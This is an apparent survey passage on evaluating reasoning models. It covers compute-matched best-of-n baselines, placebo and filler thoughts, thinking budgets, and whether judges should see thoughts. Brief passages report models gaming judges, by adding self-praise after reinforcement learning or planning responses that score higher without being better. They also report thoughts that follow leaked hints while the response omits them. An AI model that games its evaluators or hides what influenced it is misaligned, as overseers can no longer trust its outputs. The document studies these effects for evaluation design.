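One could object that best-of-n has an unfair advantage, because a reward model trained on thousands of human preferences picks the direct model's answer, while the thinking model is used without one. If best-of-n wins, the reason might be those preferences and not the extra compute.

How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that owns a good reward model can use it in its product, so best-of-n is a practical alternative use of its inference compute. The objection matters more when the claim is about why thinking helps.

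It is also weaker when both models were trained against the same reward model, as the two Llama copies were, because both have already learned from its preferences. The direct arm would still use that information a second time, at inference. If the training reward model is also the selector, the direct model's candidates may all score well because of that training, and the highest score may reflect a quirk of the reward model.

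One way to exclude outside information is to have the direct model choose among its own candidates, much as a thinking model evaluates its own draft. Small models are poor at this self-selection, however. The table compares Mirzaei's results for one sampled attempt, the model's own choice among eight attempts, and a majority vote over the same eight. Each cell gives accuracy on school problems, then on competition problems.

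| Model | One attempt | Own choice of eight | Vote over the same eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.1 / 44.1 | 71.3 / 46.7 | 79.3 / 58.0 |
| 3 billion | 84.4 / 55.7 | 84.0 / 52.0 | 89.3 / 69.3 |
| 7 billion | 90.1 / 67.9 | 90.7 / 71.3 | 92.7 / 72.7 |

The vote shows that the eight attempts contained useful information, but the two smaller models could barely use it when choosing among them. The smallest model picked the first candidate about three-quarters of the time, while an unbiased selector would pick it about one time in eight. The 7-billion-parameter model's choices were nearly as good as the vote. A thinking model that beats a direct model with self-selection may therefore win only because the direct model selects poorly among its own attempts. The evaluator should shuffle the candidates, check how often the model picks each position, and report how often its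 choices agree with the judge's.

A fairer design uses the same reward model to select responses in both arms. If a thinking output takes twice as much compute as a direct response, the evaluator can compare best-of-4 with thinking against best-of-8 without it. The thinking arm then wins only if thinking helps more than doubling the number of candidates. The reward model should score only the responses in both arms, so that it doesn't reward the thoughts themselves.

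In this design, scoring adds compute both with and without thinking, so the ratio between them changes. In the earlier example, a thinking output took 1.9 times as many FLOPs as a direct response. When a reward model of the same size also scores each candidate, the ratio falls to 1.4, because the reward model doesn't process the thought. By that measure, best-of-4 with thinking should be compared with best-of-5 or best-of-6 without it.

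## Testing whether the content of the thoughts matters

If a thinking model beats best-of-n at equal compute, its thoughts are a good use of tokens, but their content may still not matter. A language model computes something for every token in its context, and later tokens can use the results. Even a row of dots therefore gives the model more computation before it responds, so testing whether the content matters requires a comparison with placebo thoughts.

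The model writes a thought, a program replaces it with a different text, and the same model writes a response from there. A judge compares this response with the one that follows the model's own thought. The weights, prompt and sampling settings are the same, so any systematic difference comes from replacing the thought. The evaluator must be able to edit the thought, which usually requires a model with open weights.

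### Ways to change a thought

The table runs roughly from the most destructive change to the least.

| Replacement | What stays the same | What changes | What a lower win rate would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler, such as dots | Number of tokens | All the words | Extra tokens alone do not produce the whole benefit |
| Thought from another prompt | Length, style and structure | Relevance to the request | Planning in general is not enough, or the wrong plan misleads the model |
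| Own thought, shuffled | Length and vocabulary | Word order, and so most of the meaning | Keywords alone are not enough |
| Own thought, cut short | The opening | The rest of the thought, and the length | The missing part helps, or stopping midway does harm |
| Paraphrase | Meaning and approximate length | Wording | The response depends on the exact words as well as their meaning |
| Another model's thought | The prompt and the model that responds | Ideas and wording | The model's own thoughts are better, or easier for it to use |

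The best evidence that meaning matters would be scores that fall sharply when the thoughts are swapped but barely fall when they are paraphrased. The evaluator should check a sample of paraphrases, because a capable paraphrasing model may correct mistakes in the thoughts. Cutting a thought short changes both its content and its length, but adding filler after the cut restores the length.

A thought from a stronger model could also raise the win rate. That would show that the responding model can use good content, but if the thought contains a full draft, the responding model may just be copying it.

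### What filler tokens can do

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a model can learn to compute with meaningless tokens. They trained a small, 34-million-parameter Llama model from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM. Each input is a list of short digit strings, and the model must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits.

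The model reached 100% accuracy with dots between the input and the answer, but its accuracy was low without them, even after five times as many training steps. The model could solve the puzzle by using each dot to add one pair of inputs and search for a third that completes the sum. It could then use the final token to check whether any dot produced a match.

This works because the pairs can be processed independently. Dots cannot help in the same way when each step needs the result of the one before, since they all pass through the same fixed number of layers. A written thought can help because each word becomes input to the next step. A transformer with a reasonable number of filler tokens can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve. Writing out enough intermediate steps lets it solve problems believed to lie outside that class. A filler thought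 with the same number of tokens therefore controls for extra parallel computation, but not for step-by-step computation that depends on the written words.

The model learned to use the dots only when its training data included worked solutions that split into independent parts. Ordinary step-by-step solutions were not enough. Pfau and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which filler did not improve the scores of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common question-answering and math benchmarks.

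Later results are mixed.

- *Small and mid-sized models.* *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on two multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly in smaller models. But more than 64 padding tokens severely reduced accuracy in all but one of the models.
- *A large open model.* *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests Qwen3-235B on three synthetic tasks. Every kind of filler helped with counting variables, and none helped with arithmetic. On multiplication, where the model scored 90.6%, filler made of Fibonacci numbers added 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colors cut accuracy to nearly zero.
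- *Frontier models.* *Think Fast* (2026) finds practically no effect of filler across its benchmarks as a whole. Repeating the question helped GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus models moderately, so these models seem to benefit more from rereading the question than from blank space.

When filler helps, the model seems to be doing real computation at the filler positions. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) recovers intermediate values of multi-step problems from large models' internal activity at those positions. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a filler thought does nothing. But these tasks all have correct answers, and the effect varies widely by task, so the results are weak evidence about whether filler would improve a meal plan.

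### Random, swapped and shuffled thoughts

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) ran three of these tests on five open models in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*. The models first reasoned through multiple-choice questions. The researchers then cut each reasoning trace at every tenth of its length, gave the opening part back to the model, and made it answer with a single letter. They compared the model's own trace with three controls of the same length: random tokens, a trace from another question, and the model's own trace with its tokens shuffled.

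The table shows results for full-length traces. Each cell gives the result on GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options) first and MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions with up to ten options) second. The last four columns show the percentage-point change from the accuracy without a trace.

| Model | No trace | Own trace | Random tokens | Another question's trace | Own trace, shuffled |
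|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.8 / 40.4 | +23.6 / +29.2 | +4.2 / −0.3 | +3.0 / −6.2 | +9.3 / +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.8 / 43.1 | +18.2 / +18.1 | +3.7 / +0.7 | +1.9 / −7.2 | +5.1 / +4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.4 / 50.4 | +24.1 / +26.2 | +0.5 / −0.8 | −0.2 / −14.1 | +6.7 / +6.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.6 / 42.5 | +25.1 / +32.1 | −0.2 / −1.0 | −5.7 / −18.4 | +4.2 / +10.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42.3 / 46.4 | +30.8 / +33.1 | −3.9 / −1.6 | −3.0 / −13.3 | +0.3 / +10.8 |

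Random tokens changed accuracy by at most about four points in either direction, so extra length explains almost none of the gain. Traces with their words shuffled kept a quarter to a third of the gain on MMLU-Pro, probably in part because a trace that repeatedly mentions one option still indicates which option it favored.

On MMLU-Pro, giving a model the trace from another question hurt its performance. With its own trace, gpt-oss-20b scored 50.5 points higher than with the swapped one, but only 32.1 of those points came from having the right trace, and the other 18.4 came from the harm done by the wrong one. An evaluator who compares only intact and swapped traces will therefore overstate how much the content helps.

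*Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) found the same order in Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. Averaged over several stopping points, swapped traces reduced accuracy by about 18 points compared with the model's own traces, and shuffled and random tokens reduced it by less. This is not an independent replication, because the two studies share authors, models and benchmarks.

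The results are strong evidence that content matters for multiple-choice questions, but they may not carry over to preferences. A reasoning trace often states the answer before the trace ends, so part of the gain may come from copying the answer letter. The same issue arises when a thought drafts the whole response, but not when it only plans the response.

The models also had to answer in one token, with no chance to recover from a bad trace. Ballon and colleagues measured how much that chance matters by giving one model's misleading partial traces to another model. On MMLU-Pro questions that gpt-oss-20b got wrong, gpt-oss-120b answered correctly 17.7% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 61.1% when it could continue reasoning. A model that writes a 600-token response can also correct itself as it writes, so a bad thought may harm an open-ended response less than a one-letter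 answer.

### Thinking-budget curves

A thinking-budget curve plots a model's score against the number of tokens in its thoughts. Bhaskar and colleagues measured three points on this curve for the warm-started thinking model they built on Llama-3.1-8B. For the lowest point, they closed the thought after at most 127 tokens. For the middle point, they did not intervene, and the thoughts averaged about 260 tokens. For the highest point, whenever the model stopped before 513 tokens, they added a sentence telling it to wait and re-analyze its plan to make a better response. The first row of the table is the matched direct model.

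| Thought | WildBench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Chat average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct model) | 33.2 | 46.7 | 16.3 | 32.1 |
| Under 128 tokens | 23.5 | 44.9 | 13.1 | 27.2 |
| About 260 tokens | 38.1 | 52.3 | 15.9 | 35.4 |
| Over 512 tokens | 42.7 | 52.6 | 17.2 | 37.5 |

The score rises with the budget, but most of the rise comes before the model's natural length. Beyond that length, the chat average gains 2.1 points, mainly from WildBench, and the length-controlled AlpacaEval score gains only 0.3.

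A rising curve does not separate content from compute, because a longer thought has more of both. The ways of setting the budget also have their own effects. With short thoughts, the thinking model scores 4.9 points below the direct model, which has no thoughts. The low end of the curve therefore seems to reflect the harm of interrupting a plan as well as the loss of tokens. At the high end, the added sentence is an instruction to improve the response, which might help even if the model wrote little after it.

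Carlon and colleagues let the gpt-oss models finish reasoning at low or medium effort, then stopped high-effort reasoning on the same question after the same number of tokens. Although the length was the same, answers from the finished reasoning were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. At a fixed cutoff of 512 tokens, most of the advantage of lower effort came from finishing sooner.

They also found a smaller difference when both thoughts were unfinished. Asking Qwen3-14B to be concise and reach a usable answer early raised its MMLU-Pro accuracy by 3.8 points with a 512-token limit. On questions where the model was still reasoning at the limit both with and without this instruction, the gain was 2.7 points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.0). Both versions used exactly 512 tokens on these questions, so the number of tokens cannot explain the gain, but the questions are a selected set.

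A budget experiment would be more informative if it also plotted a curve for filler of the same lengths. If the two curves rise together, extra tokens are probably enough to produce the benefit. If only the curve for real thoughts rises, the benefit depends on what the model writes.

### Reasoning written after the answer

Asking a model for reasoning can change its answer even when the reasoning comes after the answer. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to state the final answer immediately and then justify it. A language model writes from left to right, so the justification cannot influence the answer. Accuracy still improved in about 85% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 19.8% to 28.7% on one set of competition math problems. But gains on general knowledge were usually small, and four of ten open models did worse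 on GSM8K.

The instruction itself must have caused these gains. The wording of a prompt that asks for a thought might likewise improve the response, independently of the thought.

This suggests a control for order. One arm plans and then responds, and the other responds and then writes a plan, which the evaluator removes. Both arms are asked to plan and use about as many tokens, but only the first can use its plan to write the response. If the first arm wins, the wording of the request is unlikely to be the reason. The control needs its own training, because a model trained to think first has no practice with the reverse order. Sin and colleagues offer a starting point, as they also trained models on justifications that followed answers, and this improved accuracy in 91% of the settings they tested. Their benchmarks all have correct answers, so the size of the effect on preferences is unknown.

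### When the placebo itself does harm

The main objection to these tests is that an altered thought is unlike anything the model saw in training. A model trained only to respond after a sensible plan may write badly after 800 dots just because the dots are unfamiliar. A drop in win rate would then not show whether the original plan was useful.

The evidence supports this objection. Lists of fruits made Qwen3 much worse at multiplication even though they contained no misleading arithmetic, and the thinking model with interrupted thoughts did worse than the direct model. A careful study would use all three good replies to the objection.

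#### Train a placebo arm

The most convincing reply is to train another copy of the model in the same way as the thinking copy, but with filler in place of thoughts, so that filler is normal for it. The 3SUM experiment and the trained "pause" tokens that *Thinking Without Words* (2026) reviews are precedents.

DPO makes this simple. If the winning and losing outputs for a prompt both begin with the same filler f, then

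log π(w) = log π(f) + log π(response in w | f),

and the same holds for l. The loss depends only on the difference between w and l, so the terms for f cancel and training changes only how the model responds after the filler. With GRPO, the developer can leave the filler tokens out of the loss.

If the placebo copy performs as well as the thinking copy, that would be strong evidence that the content of the thoughts is not important. If it performs worse, the result is harder to interpret, because it is difficult to train models to use filler. It would still show that this training recipe works better with meaningful thoughts than with filler, which is what a developer needs to know.

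#### Make small edits

An evaluator can also change one idea and leave the rest of the thought unchanged. In the meal-plan example, the evaluator could replace the line about the nut allergy with an equally long remark about portion sizes. The thought still looks normal, so if the response now includes peanuts, the missing line is the likely reason.

Bhaskar and colleagues provide some candidates for such edits. They used GPT-4.1-mini to compare one model's thoughts on WildBench prompts before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the model more often began by listing the constraints in the request, and it returned to earlier parts of its plan to refine them. Removing those passages would test whether they contribute to the gain.

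#### Check that the test works

Putting the model's own thought back unchanged should not affect its answer. When Carlon and colleagues ran this kind of check, the new answers agreed with the originals 98.3% to 100% of the time. They reinserted the exact tokens, because converting them to text and back can split words differently.

A positive control is a change to the thought that should improve the response. The evaluator can choose prompts on which the model missed a constraint and add a line about that constraint to the thought. If the judge's ratings do not improve, the model may be ignoring its thoughts, or the judge may be missing the improvement. Either way, a null result from the placebo would mean little.

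### A design for a preference benchmark

This design compares an intact, a swapped and a filler thought, with an empty thought as a reference.

1. Choose 500 prompts that the model did not see in training. Have the thinking model write one thought for each and record its length in tokens.
2. Within each task category, sort the prompts by thought length, pair neighbors, and exchange the two thoughts in each pair. The intact and swapped arms then contain exactly the same 500 thoughts.
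3. For the filler arm, replace each thought with the same number of filler tokens. Try several kinds of filler on validation prompts and keep the one that gives the best responses, so that the placebo is as strong as possible.
4. Have the model write a new response in every arm, including the intact one, with the same sampling settings.
5. Remove everything except the responses, and have the judge read each pair in both orders.

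Three matches take 3,000 judge calls. The results below are invented to show how to read them.

| Match | Win rate of the first arm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intact against filler | 56% | 51.6–60.4 |
| Filler against empty | 51% | 46.6–55.4 |
| Intact against swapped | 68% | 63.9–72.1 |

The first match suggests that the content helps, provided that the filler itself does no harm. The second gives some evidence that it doesn't, since the model does about as well with filler as with no thought, although an empty thought may be just as unfamiliar to the model. The second match also shows no sign that the extra tokens help, but its interval includes a benefit of up to five points.

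The 68% may overstate the benefit of the thoughts, because a swapped thought can lead the model to answer the wrong request. If this happened on 60 prompts and the intact arm won all of them, it would have won about 64% of the other 440. The evaluator should report both figures and use the comparison with filler to estimate the benefit.

If filler beat the empty thought and tied with the intact one, the extra tokens would explain the benefit. If the other three arms all tied with the intact one, the thoughts would not be affecting the responses. Any lead over the matched direct model would then have to come from differences in what the two models learned during training.

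Response lengths can also differ between the arms, so each match needs both a raw and a length-controlled win rate. 500 prompts are too few to detect a small effect reliably. If the true win rate of intact thoughts over filler were 54%, the evaluator would need about 1,200 prompts to have an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes 50%.

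## Deciding whether judges see the thoughts

If a judge can read the thought, the thought can lead it to prefer a response without making that response better. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had language models mark answers to factual questions as right or wrong. Qwen3-8B accepted about half of the wrong answers when it saw them alone, and 86% of the same answers when it also saw the reasoning behind them.

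### Three readers

Researchers can decide separately whether to show the thoughts to the reward model during training, the model judge during evaluation, and the human raters. The consequences depend on which of them sees the thoughts.

If the reward model is given the thoughts, training teaches the model to write thoughts that score well whether or not they help. If the model judge is given them, only the measured win rate changes, and an evaluator who notices can have the stored responses judged again without them. Repeating a human evaluation costs much more and requires new raters, because the original ones have already read the thoughts.

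Wu and colleagues kept thoughts from the reward model, as Bhaskar and colleagues did, and give two reasons. First, no available judge could evaluate thoughts, and building one would be hard because human thoughts are difficult to collect. Second, users care about the response, so optimizing it directly seemed safer than optimizing a stand-in.

Scoring only the responses rules out the possibility that a gain came from rewarding impressive thoughts. But the model can still use its thoughts to plan a response that scores higher without being better, or move persuasive reasoning into the response, where it will be scored.

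Scoring only the response also doesn't ensure that the thought is accurate, or even readable. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, illustrates what outcome-only rewards can do with the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning mixed languages and was hard to follow. A good response is therefore weak evidence that the thought behind it is accurate and readable.

The final judges may see different text from what the reward model saw in training. Bhaskar and colleagues describe a human evaluation with a blind ranking of three responses per prompt. They use "response" for the text after the reasoning, so the raters presumably saw no thoughts, but they do not state this. Evaluators should state whether each group of judges saw the thoughts.

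### Separating the thought from the response

Hiding a thought is a small programming task with several ways to go wrong.

1. Choose a marker that rarely appears in ordinary text. The generic prompt in *Thinking LLMs* uses the phrase "Here is my response:", which a model might also write when drafting an email. The specific prompt uses a short tag, which is safer.
2. Save the full output, and store the thought and the response separately. Send only the response to the judge.
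3. Decide in advance what to do when the marker appears twice. A model may write it before a draft and again before the final version. Splitting at the first marker shows the judge the draft, and splitting at the last one hides it. If the model is part of a product, use the product's rule.
4. Label every output as complete, missing its marker, stopped by the token limit during the thought, or cut off during the response. Count each type for both models, since a direct model can also run out of tokens.
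5. Test the program on an output with no marker. In many programming languages, splitting a text at a marker that is not there returns the whole text. The judge would then read the thought in exactly the cases where the model failed to separate it.

Even after a correct split, the response may contain text that belongs in the thought. A search for these leaks should look for comments on the writing process, such as "my draft" or "the user wants", and for references to something the reader cannot see, such as "as my evaluation noted". Overlap between the thought and the response is not enough to identify a leak, because a model that drafts its response in the thought may properly reuse whole sentences. A person should then read a sample of both flagged and unflagged responses.

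Some of these phrases also occur in ordinary writing, so the direct model's responses need the same search. The rate among those responses shows roughly how many false alarms to expect.

Reasoning that leaks into the answer should stay in the main comparison, because users would read it too. The evaluator can then repeat the analysis without the affected prompts. If the win rate changes by more than the smaller sample would explain, the judge may be reacting to the leaks.

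### What to do with failed outputs

Dropping failed outputs makes a thinking model look better than it is. Suppose an evaluation has 80 easy prompts and 20 hard ones. The thinking model produces no response on ten of the hard prompts. When it does finish, it wins 60% of the easy prompts and 40% of the hard ones.

| Treatment of the ten failures | Wins | Prompts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 48 + 4 | 90 | 57.8% |
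| Sample again until the model finishes | 48 + 8 | 100 | 56.0% |
| Count them as losses | 48 + 4 | 100 | 52.0% |

Dropping the failures gives the highest score because it removes ten losses and leaves an easier set of prompts. Sampling again is right for a product that retries automatically, as long as the evaluator counts the extra compute. The 56.0% is based on the assumption that responses from a second attempt are as good as the others. If the product doesn't retry automatically, the failures should count as losses.

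Wu and colleagues used outputs with missing markers as losing examples because the rate of such outputs fluctuated during training. They usually made up no more than 10% of the losing examples in a round, but the rate was much harder to control with the prompt that asks for a draft and an evaluation.

That prompt also produced the headline AlpacaEval score of 52.5%, but the researchers resampled failed outputs during evaluation. If 8% of the model's first attempts had failed and counted as losses, the score would have been about 48.3%, nearly the same as the direct copy's 48.4%. Only the thinking copy can fail this way, because the direct copy has no marker to leave out.

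### Measuring the effect of a visible thought

The cleanest test has judges assess the same responses with and without the thoughts.

1. Generate each response once and use the stored text in every condition.
2. Prepare four conditions: the response alone, the response with its own thought, the response with a thought of similar length from another prompt, and the response with its own thought after the evaluator has planted one error in it.
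3. Use the same instructions in every condition, including a sentence that tells judges to assess the response.
4. Randomize which response appears first. A model judge can read each pair in both orders, in separate calls.
5. Assign each human rater to one condition at random, and spread every prompt across all the conditions. Raters who have read a thought will remember it when they meet the response again, and those who see several conditions may guess the purpose of the study.

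In a match against a direct model, only one response has a thought, so showing the thought also reveals to the judge which model was thinking. Showing the irrelevant thought reveals this too. If the irrelevant thought raises the win rate as much as the model's own thought does, the judge is rewarding the presence of a thought.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, offer a good method for planting errors. They put one error into each of 42 reasoning traces, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step, and checked each by hand. Participants had to point to the faulty step and then choose the type of error from five options, three of which were never the right answer. This separates people who found the error from those who were only suspicious.

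A lower win rate with a flawed thought does not mean that the judge has become more accurate, because the response hasn't changed. To find out whether thoughts help, the evaluator needs responses of known quality. In the meal-plan example, half of the plans could include peanut noodles despite the user's nut allergy. The evaluator then compares how often the judge accepts the sound plans and the dangerous ones:

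gap = acceptance rate for good responses − acceptance rate for bad responses.

A thought widens the gap between the two acceptance rates if it provides useful evidence, but if it merely persuades, it raises both rates and leaves the gap the same or smaller.

### Model judges that read the reasoning

Tu and colleagues ran the most informative experiment of this kind on model judges. They took 500 questions from each of four datasets, two factual and two mathematical, and collected answers from four models. Ten judges then marked the answers right or wrong, with and without seeing the reasoning behind them.

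The table covers Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The model got 23.2% of them right. Each cell gives the percentage without the reasoning, then with it. The table converts the published error rates from shares of all answers into shares of the right answers and of the wrong answers.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
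| Qwen3-8B | 84.5 / 95.7 | 49.7 / 85.7 | 34.8 / 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0 / 94.0 | 58.1 / 74.5 | 35.9 / 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.8 / 82.8 | 30.5 / 28.6 | 58.3 / 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.4 / 75.0 | 45.1 / 23.4 | 46.3 / 51.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.5 / 56.0 | 28.6 / 7.6 | 61.9 / 48.4 |

The reasoning made the two weaker judges more lenient toward wrong answers and the three stronger judges stricter. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use reasoning to catch errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement with the correct verdict rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, which seems to support this.

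But more than three-quarters of these answers were wrong, so almost any judge that becomes stricter will be more accurate. Claude also began rejecting many right answers. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, the same acceptance rates would have lowered its accuracy from about 81% to 74%. Of the five judges, only DeepSeek-V3.1 had a wider gap with the reasoning, and its five-point gain could be noise because the sample had only 116 right answers.

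The results were misleading in the opposite direction on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where 94% of the answers were right. Qwen3-8B's agreement with the truth rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the reasoning, because it then accepted nearly every answer. It accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12. An evaluator who tests a judge only on easy prompts could wrongly conclude that seeing the thoughts improved it.

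More polished reasoning can also mislead stronger judges. All the judges accepted more answers with reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1 than without it.

The study also tested irrelevant and false material. The researchers inserted four statements unrelated to the question, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the beginning or the end of the reasoning. In this part of the study, 44.8% of the answers were correct. The table shows the share of answers that each judge accepted.

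| Judge | Answer alone | With reasoning | True statements at the start | True statements at the end | False statements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 47.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

The statements were irrelevant to the answers, but DeepSeek-V3.1 went from accepting about a quarter of the answers to almost none. GPT-4o judged answers more harshly when irrelevant statements at the start were true than when they were false. These judges seem to have marked down the answers because the reasoning looked incoherent. Llama-3.1-8B barely reacted, accepting over 90% of the answers whenever it saw reasoning.

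A judge with this habit could penalize a thinking model for messy thoughts even when they led to a good response. Thoughts normally include drafts and false starts, so this is a real risk when the evaluator shows judges the full thoughts.

The judges in this study had to give a verdict without reasoning first. They also marked facts as right or wrong, and a judge that doesn't know a fact can rely on little except the reasoning it is shown. A judge reading a meal plan can check much of it against the request. Visible thoughts might therefore have a smaller effect on preferences between such responses, but we can't tell from this experiment how much smaller.

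### People who read the reasoning

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar test on people. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow the reasoning on hard math, physics and chemistry problems but would rarely be able to solve them. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The researchers randomly assigned 25 participants to each of five conditions.

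| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| Explanation in favor, written afterward | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against, written afterward | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them, because the traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. But in their own data, people who saw the full trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones.

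The samples are too small to be conclusive. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgments, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about seven points. The true standard error is probably larger, because each person made several judgments. This study could have missed a ten-point increase in the acceptance of wrong answers caused by showing the full trace.

The helpfulness ratings further support the worry about persuasion. When participants called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. This may be partly because people call a trace helpful once it has convinced them. Either way, that a rater found a thought useful is poor evidence that it improved the rating.

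Lim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing six ways of presenting reasoning to 50 participants. People preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in simple step-by-step reasoning. With the preferred formats, they also reported errors in correct reasoning more often, and they showed high trust and little willingness to check. Models trained to plan their responses write thoughts much like these preferred formats.

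In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 participants to read reasoning about moral scenarios that contained planted omissions, contradictions or invented details. People often trusted the reasoning despite its flaws if they agreed with its conclusion. A confident tone made them scrutinize the reasoning less, although it hardly changed how much they agreed with it or said they trusted it. In a preference evaluation, a rater who already likes a response may therefore read its thought less critically.

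### Cues that remain when thoughts are hidden

#### Waiting time

In a live comparison, a user can often tell that a model is thinking because its response starts later. Scale AI, for example, streamed both responses as the models generated them. An evaluator can hold both responses until the slower one is complete and then display them together, rather than correct for loading time afterward. Evaluations of stored responses don't have this problem.

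Equal waiting times are the right choice for measuring response quality. If the aim is to predict which model users will choose in a product, the delay should stay because it is part of their experience.

#### Summaries

A summary of the thoughts can affect judges differently from the thoughts themselves. In the study by Palod and colleagues, the summary increased acceptance of right answers by 5.6 points, compared with 14.6 for the full trace, although the samples are too small to be sure that the two effects differ.

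Summarizing a model's reasoning can also remove the parts that would make a reader doubt the answer. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) used reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro that was too long for participants to read. For the longer of two shortened versions, the researchers had a model write three reasons supporting the final decision, as if working it out in the moment. The reported increase in trust is therefore a response to edited reasoning, and may not carry over to raw thoughts that include hesitations and discarded options.

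An evaluator who shows summaries should save the exact text that each judge saw, along with the prompt that produced it.

#### Phrases and style in the response

Judges who see only the responses can still read claims that the work was careful. In one comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues, reinforcement learning increased the share of responses containing self-praise, such as a claim to be comprehensive, by 22 percentage points for the thinking model and 11 for the direct one.

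The citation experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that judges respond to such signals. Source labels had the strongest effect, and adding evidence without them did not produce the full effect. The judges often explained their verdicts by calling the cited answer better supported or easier to verify, even though its content was the same. Phrases such as "after checking each option" might work in the same way, but these experiments did not isolate their effect.

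Style can carry a similar signal. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares stories by reasoning models with stories by other models. A panel of model judges preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred it 55.2% of the time. The paper links the model judges' preference partly to surface style, which remains in the response after an evaluator removes the thought.

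To look for these cues, the evaluator can ask separate raters to guess which response followed a thought. If they do no better than chance, the responses contain no obvious sign of the thought. If they do better, they may have noticed a stock phrase, or they may have picked the better response. The evaluator can then delete comments about effort and checking from both models' responses and have the edited responses judged again. If the win rate falls, the judges were probably rewarding those comments.

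### What live arenas show

Public arenas do not clearly document how much of a model's thoughts voters see. In SEAL Showdown, the arena run by Scale AI, users see two responses side by side and learn the models' names only after voting. The published method describes this setup in detail but does not specify whether users can open the thoughts of the Claude models that run with extended thinking. These models' ranks therefore reflect both the quality of their responses and whether voters could see their thoughts, which is unknown.

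Even with the names hidden, the comparison is not fully blind, because one of the two responses always comes from the model the user was already talking to. The user may recognize its style or speed. The regression behind the ranking includes a term to account for this.

Showing judges whatever reasoning each company makes available would also treat models unequally. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries, while DeepSeek R1 shows its full reasoning. An arena could therefore compare one model's raw thoughts with a summary of another's.

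Anyone citing an arena rank as evidence about thinking should therefore try several comparisons that include reasoning models and record what appears on the screen. They should also note the date, because a site redesign could change the display.

### When judges should see the thoughts

In an example from *Thinking LLMs*, a user asks which dog breed is the smallest. In its thought, the model drafts an answer naming the Chihuahua, then writes that it is "not certain if it's the absolute smallest". The response names the Chihuahua without expressing any doubt, so a judge who reads only the response sees a confident answer that is correct on the main point. A judge who also reads the thought might admire the model's care, lose confidence in a correct answer, or object that the model kept its doubts from the user.

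To test whether thinking improves responses, judges should not see the thoughts. The user asked for an answer, and a good answer is no worse if the thoughts before it included a bad one.

The case for showing judges the thoughts is stronger when users will see them in the product. Thoughts may help users notice that the system misunderstood their request before they act on the response. The evaluator should reproduce the product's display, because a summary behind a button exposes judges to much less of the reasoning than a full thought above the response. The result predicts what users will prefer, but it doesn't measure how good the responses are, because users can prefer a system for its persuasive thoughts.

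Judges also need to see the thought when they are assessing it. A math tutor's working is part of what the student needs, and an auditor may want to know whether a model used information it should have ignored. Young gave 12 open models questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's suggested answer or a leaked answer key, and examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the thought but not in the response, so a judge who read only the response would miss these clues. The reverse happened in only 0.5%.

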